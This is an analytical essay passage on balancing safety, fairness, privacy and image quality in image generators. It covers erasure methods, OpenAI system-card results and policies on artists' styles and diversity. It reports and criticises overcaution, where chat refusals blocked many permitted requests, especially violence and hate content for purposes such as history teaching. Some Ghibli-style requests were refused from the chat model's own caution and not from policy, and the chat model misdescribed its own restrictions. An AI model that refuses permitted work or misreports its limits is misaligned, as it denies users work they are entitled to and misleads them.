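None of the 15 models is best at everything. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has the best racial balance and the worst privacy score, while Show-o has the best privacy score and the worst gender balance. But these results aren't evidence of a general trade-off. Gender balance has a rank correlation of about 0.25 with low toxicity and about −0.2 with privacy, and with so few models, neither differs reliably from zero. The models also differ in size, data and design, so comparing them can't show what happens to one model when its developer changes it.

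The gender score can also miss stereotypes. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 0.014, which corresponds to a split of about 57–43, but on prompts naming professions, Li and colleagues measured a deviation of 0.68 for the same model, or about 84–16. The T2ISafety prompts describe traits, activities and illnesses but not jobs, and the score pools everyone, so opposite stereotypes can cancel out.

The race scores are less reliable than the gender scores. ImageGuard's agreement with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.84 for gender but 0.32 for race. Most models also scored worst on race, so some of that apparent bias may come from the classifier's errors.

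Li and colleagues also tested four safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows the share of safe images.

| Method | Sexual | Violence | All six toxicity tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 42.8% | 52.7% |
| ESD | 72.7% | 45.8% | 64.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 81.9% | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| UCE | 77.1% | 67.3% | 71.1% |
| MACE | 89.9% | 76.1% | 79.9% |

(The supplement gives different category scores for the unedited model, such as 27.7% for sexual content, so small differences here may not mean much.)

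They ran these methods only on the toxicity prompts, so the results show each method's intended benefit but don't measure any side effects on gender, race or privacy. Running the 236 fairness prompts through the four modified models would have taken little extra work, and would have tested UCE and MACE for the kind of gender shift that Wei and colleagues had found in other methods. The benchmark also doesn't score whether a picture matches its prompt. This favours aggressive methods such as MACE, which left almost no unrelated content recognisable when George and colleagues used it to remove styles.

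### Lost detail behind good quality scores

Researchers usually check for general damage with FID and CLIP score. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found that these scores can miss damage to detail. The 12 earlier safety methods they reviewed had all been evaluated with FID, CLIP score or both. They then retested several with TIFA, which uses questions about each picture to check whether it has the objects, numbers, colours and relationships described in the prompt.

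DES, one of the methods, makes a model safer by retraining its text encoder. It lowered the model's TIFA score from 76.3 to 71.6, a drop of 6.2%, and the drop on prompts about food was 13.0%. AdvUnlearn scored lower still, at 63.1. DES seemed to do almost no harm on two other measures, improving FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and lowering CLIP score only from 26.5 to 25.5. A picture with two vases instead of three, or a beak of the wrong colour, can keep a high CLIP score because it still resembles the prompt overall.

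The explanation lies in the prompt embeddings. Yousaf and colleagues measure their spread as the average squared distance of $B$ harmless prompts from their mean:

$$S = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert z_i - \bar z\rVert^2$$

Safety training reduced the spread of the embeddings to 80% of its original value with DES and 72% with AdvUnlearn. As embeddings crowd together, the image network has less information for distinguishing "two golden retrievers" from "three". Which prompts were nearest to one another also changed. By both measures, the categories of prompts that changed most under DES also lost the most detail, with correlations of about 0.9. This supports the explanation that crowding causes the loss of detail but does not prove it, because stronger retraining could cause both effects.

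Their repair, SAGE, adds two terms to DES's training loss. One penalises the model only if the spread falls below its original value:

$$L_{\text{spread}} = \max(0,\ S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}})$$

The other is meant to preserve the similarities between neighbouring prompts. As printed, it is lowest when neighbours become identical, so the spread term has to prevent that. SAGE raised the TIFA score to 75.4, close to the original 76.3, while attacks on the model succeeded 1.2% of the time, compared with 67.6% before any safety training. Since the model regained most of the lost detail and remained safe, the loss looks like a repairable side effect of DES rather than an unavoidable result of making the model safe.

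The crowding could also affect fairness. A system that diversifies pictures by rewriting prompts needs the text encoder to keep "a female doctor" distinct from "a doctor". If safety training moves those embeddings closer together, the rewritten prompt may have less effect. A developer could check for this by running TIFA on prompts with demographic words before and after safety training, since TIFA would count a male doctor as an error when the prompt specifies "female". For prompts that don't specify gender, the developer would still have to count the people of each gender in the pictures.

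## How companies and governments rank the goals

Companies that run their own image generators can settle many of these conflicts without changing the model's weights. They write rules about which goal takes priority in a given case and apply them through layers of software around the model. OpenAI described such a system in detail in its March 2025 system card for GPT-4o image generation, which also covered the age classifier.

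### What another layer of refusals costs

A request had to pass three checks. The chat model could refuse to start the image tool. If it started the tool, text and image classifiers could still block the prompt. Finally, more classifiers and a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies examined the finished image.

OpenAI measured what the chat model's refusals added to the other two checks. Outside testers tried to get forbidden pictures, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. It also generated thousands of synthetic conversations from its written policies and assembled prompts that resembled real use. In the table, a safety score of 1 means the system produced no forbidden pictures, and an over-blocking score of 1 means it refused no permitted requests.

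| Prompts | Safety, filters only | Safety, with chat refusals | Over-blocking, filters only | Over-blocking, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Realistic | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |
| Human testers, erotic content | 0.971 | 0.979 | 0.912 | 0.884 |
| Human testers, violence, abuse and hate | 0.914 | 0.952 | 0.917 | 0.795 |

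If both scores are shares of the same prompts, chat refusals prevented 16 forbidden pictures per 1,000 of the human testers' prompts and turned away another 85 permitted requests, or about five wrongful refusals for each forbidden picture prevented. The extra layer is worthwhile if a forbidden picture does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Most people would probably accept that exchange for a sexual deepfake, but not for a gory film poster.

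On realistic prompts, both scores barely moved, with three fewer forbidden pictures and three more wrongful refusals per 1,000. So the steep trade-off appeared mainly when people were probing the limits of the policy. Even small changes matter at OpenAI's scale, though. People now create 4 billion images a week with its models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Three extra refusals per 1,000 requests would come to roughly 12 million a week. (This is probably too high, because OpenAI drew the realistic prompts from its safety categories, and most requests are nowhere near them.)

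The system was less safe on the realistic prompts than on the adversarial ones, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. Perhaps filters learn to catch the wording attackers use but miss borderline requests in everyday language.

Chat refusals increased over-blocking most in the category covering violence, abuse and hate, where the share of permitted requests refused rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. OpenAI generally allows violence in art and fiction, and it allows hateful symbols in critical, educational or neutral settings. The chat model will therefore sometimes refuse permitted requests from history teachers. People who illustrate the history of persecution need those symbols more than most, so the over-blocking could affect the groups that the rule is meant to protect. This is a guess, because OpenAI didn't split the results by the group depicted.

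These numbers are for a chat model from early 2025. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. This suggests that a better chat model could reduce both kinds of error, though the result isn't about images.

### The order the rules imply

OpenAI also tested what kinds of people appeared when a prompt, such as "a doctor", didn't specify. It generated 20 pictures for each prompt and compared GPT-4o with DALL·E 3.

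| Measure | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Men, in pictures of individuals | 86% | 79% |
| White people, in pictures of individuals | 90% | 67% |
| Black people, in pictures of individuals | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people, in pictures of individuals | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts that produced more than one gender | 35% | 46% |
| Historical and similar prompts with the expected people | 92% | 97% |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o was less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics. GPT-4o drew a more varied mix of people overall, but it drew East Asian people less often, and neither model drew Southeast Asian people often enough to register as 1%. The result for DALL·E 3 also seems inconsistent with OpenAI's 2023 finding that the people in that model's pictures tended to look female, though different prompts may explain this.

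Results for individual prompts were often more lopsided than the overall 79% figure. For 54% of prompts, all 20 pictures showed the same gender. OpenAI also reported Shannon entropy, which is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when the split is even. A 79–21 split would score 0.74, but GPT-4o scored 0.27, about the same as a 95–5 split. This gap could arise if OpenAI averaged the score over prompts, because some prompts produced nearly all men and others nearly all women.

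The last row of the table comes from prompts such as "the founding fathers", where OpenAI expected no variety. A model that always drew white men would do well on that prompt, so the score means little without the diversity results beside it. GPT-4o improved on DALL·E 3 in both. Wan and colleagues had found that DALL·E 3 lost historical accuracy when they instructed it to be diverse, so GPT-4o's results are encouraging evidence that the two aims needn't conflict if a model can recognise the context. But the two models differ in almost every other way, so the comparison can't show what caused the improvement.

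OpenAI expects the model to follow a user who specifies someone's race or gender, even if the picture is then historically wrong. It doesn't publish a ranked list of goals, but its rules imply one:

| Request | What decides | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor | Default diversity | Different people on different attempts |
| The founding fathers | Historical context | White men |
| The founding fathers as Black women | The user's instruction | Black women |
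| The founding fathers in a living artist's style | Content policy | A refusal |

Google described a similar priority for explicit instructions after it switched off Gemini's pictures of people.

Default diversity comes last in this order, so it applies only when no other rule does. This avoids Gemini's error with historical prompts, but errors in the higher layers can still undo diversity. For example, a filter that blocks too many pictures of women removes them after the model has drawn them. A strict order sets no limit on such errors, so a developer still needs something like the hard limits used in joint training.

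### Living artists and studio styles

GPT-4o could imitate some artists when a prompt named them, so OpenAI added a refusal for requests for images in the style of a living artist. DALL·E 3 already had this rule in 2023, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*.

Users tested the rule within days of the launch, filling social media with pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. Its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who is still alive, directed most of its best-known films. ChatGPT refused requests that named Miyazaki, but users could get much the same look by naming the studio. OpenAI told reporters that it "permits broader studio styles" (Fortune, 2025), and its chief executive, Sam Altman, made a Ghibli-style portrait his profile picture.

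Then ChatGPT began to refuse some Ghibli requests as well. Landymore's *ChatGPT Starts Blocking Studio Ghibli-Style Images After Trend Goes Viral* reports that a spokesperson, asked whether OpenAI had added a restriction, repeated the statement about studios. Altman wrote the same day that "we are refusing some generations that should be allowed", without mentioning Ghibli. The Decoder's tests for *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles* sometimes produced a copyright warning and sometimes the picture. The Decoder suspected that the warnings came from the chat model's own behaviour, not a deliberate rule.

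If so, this was over-blocking of the kind OpenAI had measured. A chat model that has learned to be careful about copyright can refuse requests that no policy forbids. Landymore also asked ChatGPT directly, and it answered that GPT-4o had restrictions on Ghibli's style. That is weak evidence of a real rule, because a chat model can be wrong about its own system, and this answer contradicted OpenAI's account.

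The distinction between a living artist and a studio is hard to defend on principle. Many viewers regard the Ghibli look as Miyazaki's own, but the rule protects an illustrator who works under their own name and not one whose style the public knows by a company's name. Intellectual property law doesn't protect an artist's style as such, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025). Copying a particular character or scene is a different matter. OpenAI's rule therefore gives artists' styles protection that the law doesn't, and OpenAI can decide how far that protection extends.

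OpenAI treated faces differently from styles. It had tried to stop its DALL·E models from depicting public figures, but GPT-4o could draw adult public figures unless they opted out. A famous living painter's style was protected from imitation automatically, but the painter had to ask OpenAI not to generate their face.

Refusing a request has a large advantage over erasing an artist from the model because it leaves the weights unchanged. It can't damage Mary Cassatt's style while removing Degas's, or make "a person" look more male. But the model can still produce the style if a user leaves out the artist's name and describes features such as soft colours and dreamlike landscapes.

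The rule also makes some erasure research less relevant to OpenAI's product. Experiments often remove the styles of Van Gogh, Monet or other painters who died long ago, which OpenAI's rule allows. Benchmarks that used living artists, with their permission, would be closer to the requests companies have to handle.

### What the 2026 cards report

OpenAI's April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 focuses on whether forbidden pictures reach the user. Its results show that one safeguard can make up for weakness in another. Thinking mode made far fewer forbidden pictures than the ordinary mode, but the filters missed 12.5% of them, compared with 3.9% in the ordinary mode. As a result, the rates at which forbidden pictures reached the user were nearly identical, at 0.8% and 0.9%.

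Thinking mode turns an unsafe request into a safe one. This could reduce over-blocking, because the user gets a picture instead of a refusal, but it could also change who is in the picture. If someone asks for a woman in revealing clothes, a safe version might show her in a coat or replace her with a landscape. A test that counts only forbidden pictures would give both versions the same score.

The September card compares version 2.0 with the two models behind version 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare. OpenAI again used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures.

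| Model | Made a safe picture | Blocked | Showed a forbidden picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

The newer models made more safe pictures and needed less blocking. Both changes were statistically significant, but the differences in the last column were not. For sexual content, the rate fell from 2.07% to 0.52% with Sunburst. These percentages fit a test of 193 prompts, so the drop was probably from four forbidden pictures to one. The 1.64% for version 2.0 is nearly twice the rate in the April card, presumably because the tests differed, so rates from different cards can't be reliably compared.

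The two 2026 cards contain no results on gender, race, historical accuracy or artists' styles, and no over-blocking rate. OpenAI may still test for these things without publishing the results there. The cards therefore don't show whether pictures of individuals are still 79% male, or whether the refusal for living artists still applies. An outside team could measure the current percentage of men by repeating the 2025 test, which needs only 20 pictures for each prompt.

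Provenance marks, on the other hand, have grown stronger with each card. In March 2025, OpenAI attached C2PA metadata to every image and had an internal tool for recognising its own pictures. By April 2026 it had added an invisible watermark. In September it identified the watermark as SynthID and said it covered images made through ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API. The watermark complements the metadata because it may survive a screenshot. OpenAI doesn't have to rank marking against its other goals, because it can mark every picture, whoever or whatever it shows.

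### Government rules on diversity and marking

The US federal government has discouraged AI developers from making images more diverse by changing the race or sex of historical figures. President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* on July 23, 2025. Its preamble criticizes a model that made such changes to popes, Vikings and other figures when users asked for images. The order directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles it calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

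The order covers only government purchases. It defines a language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so a standalone image generator seems to fall outside it. A chat model that also generates images is probably covered, but it is less clear whether the principles apply to the images. OpenAI's implied ranking would largely fit the order, because it already puts historical context ahead of default diversity. An undisclosed instruction to diversify the results for "a doctor" is more doubtful, because the order is against developers deliberately building in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

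The European Union's AI Act deals with provenance more directly. Article 50 requires providers of image generators to add machine-readable marks to their output, so that software can detect it as AI-made. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extra time for generators on the market before August 2, 2026, but OpenAI launched Images 2.5 and 2.6 after that date.

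The act sets no target for who should appear in pictures, though its introductory text lists "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" among ethical principles that aren't binding in themselves. A company can therefore mark its pictures for Europe and satisfy American purchasing rules with the same model. It is harder to serve both a customer who wants a diverse default and one elsewhere who forbids it.

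That case favours instructions over weight edits. Prompt rewriting may be superficial, but a company can show an instruction to a customer, change it for a particular contract or switch it off. An edit like UCE changes the model for everyone who uses that copy, and its effects on professions it didn't list are difficult to disclose because the developer may not know them.

### Who should set the order

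The case for a central default is strongest when a mistake would harm someone outside the conversation. A person who wants a sexual deepfake of a classmate has no reason to protect the classmate, and a person who wants a free imitation of an illustrator's work has little reason to protect the illustrator. Leaving these decisions to users would mean having no rule, so the company has to make them, within the law.

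User control is better suited to deciding who appears in an ordinary picture. Someone illustrating a story about their own family knows better than OpenAI who should be in it, and can specify this in the prompt. OpenAI also points to its personalisation settings. But most prompts leave such details out, so the default decides who appears in most pictures, whatever the settings allow. Other people also see the pictures. If a thousand users each accept a picture of a male engineer, all of them may be satisfied, but people who later see the thousand pictures still get a skewed impression of engineers.

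OpenAI aims to eventually adapt these defaults to the user's location, which would reopen the argument over whether they should reflect parity or workforce statistics. In a country where 95% of engineers are men, a default based on local workforce data would reproduce the imbalance that debiasing tries to reduce. A default based on the local population would correct the gender balance but could still leave out minorities almost entirely. OpenAI acknowledges that no single balance is correct, so any default will need a justification.

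A company should publish its priorities so that critics can argue with the actual choice and customers can tell whether a strange picture reflects a policy or a fault. The usual objection, that disclosure helps people get around the safeguards, is a good reason to keep blocklists and exact thresholds private, but the order of the goals and the error rates would help an attacker very little. OpenAI, for example, published its 2025 trade-off without revealing how to exploit it.

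The Ghibli refusals showed that a published rule isn't enough without measurements. OpenAI had stated its policy on studios, but users still got different results from one attempt to the next. The 2025 card came close to what outsiders need, but OpenAI measured refusals and demographics separately. OpenAI could run one set of permitted prompts about different groups through the whole system and report, for each group, how many requests the chat model refused, how many pictures the filters blocked, and who appeared in the pictures that reached the user.
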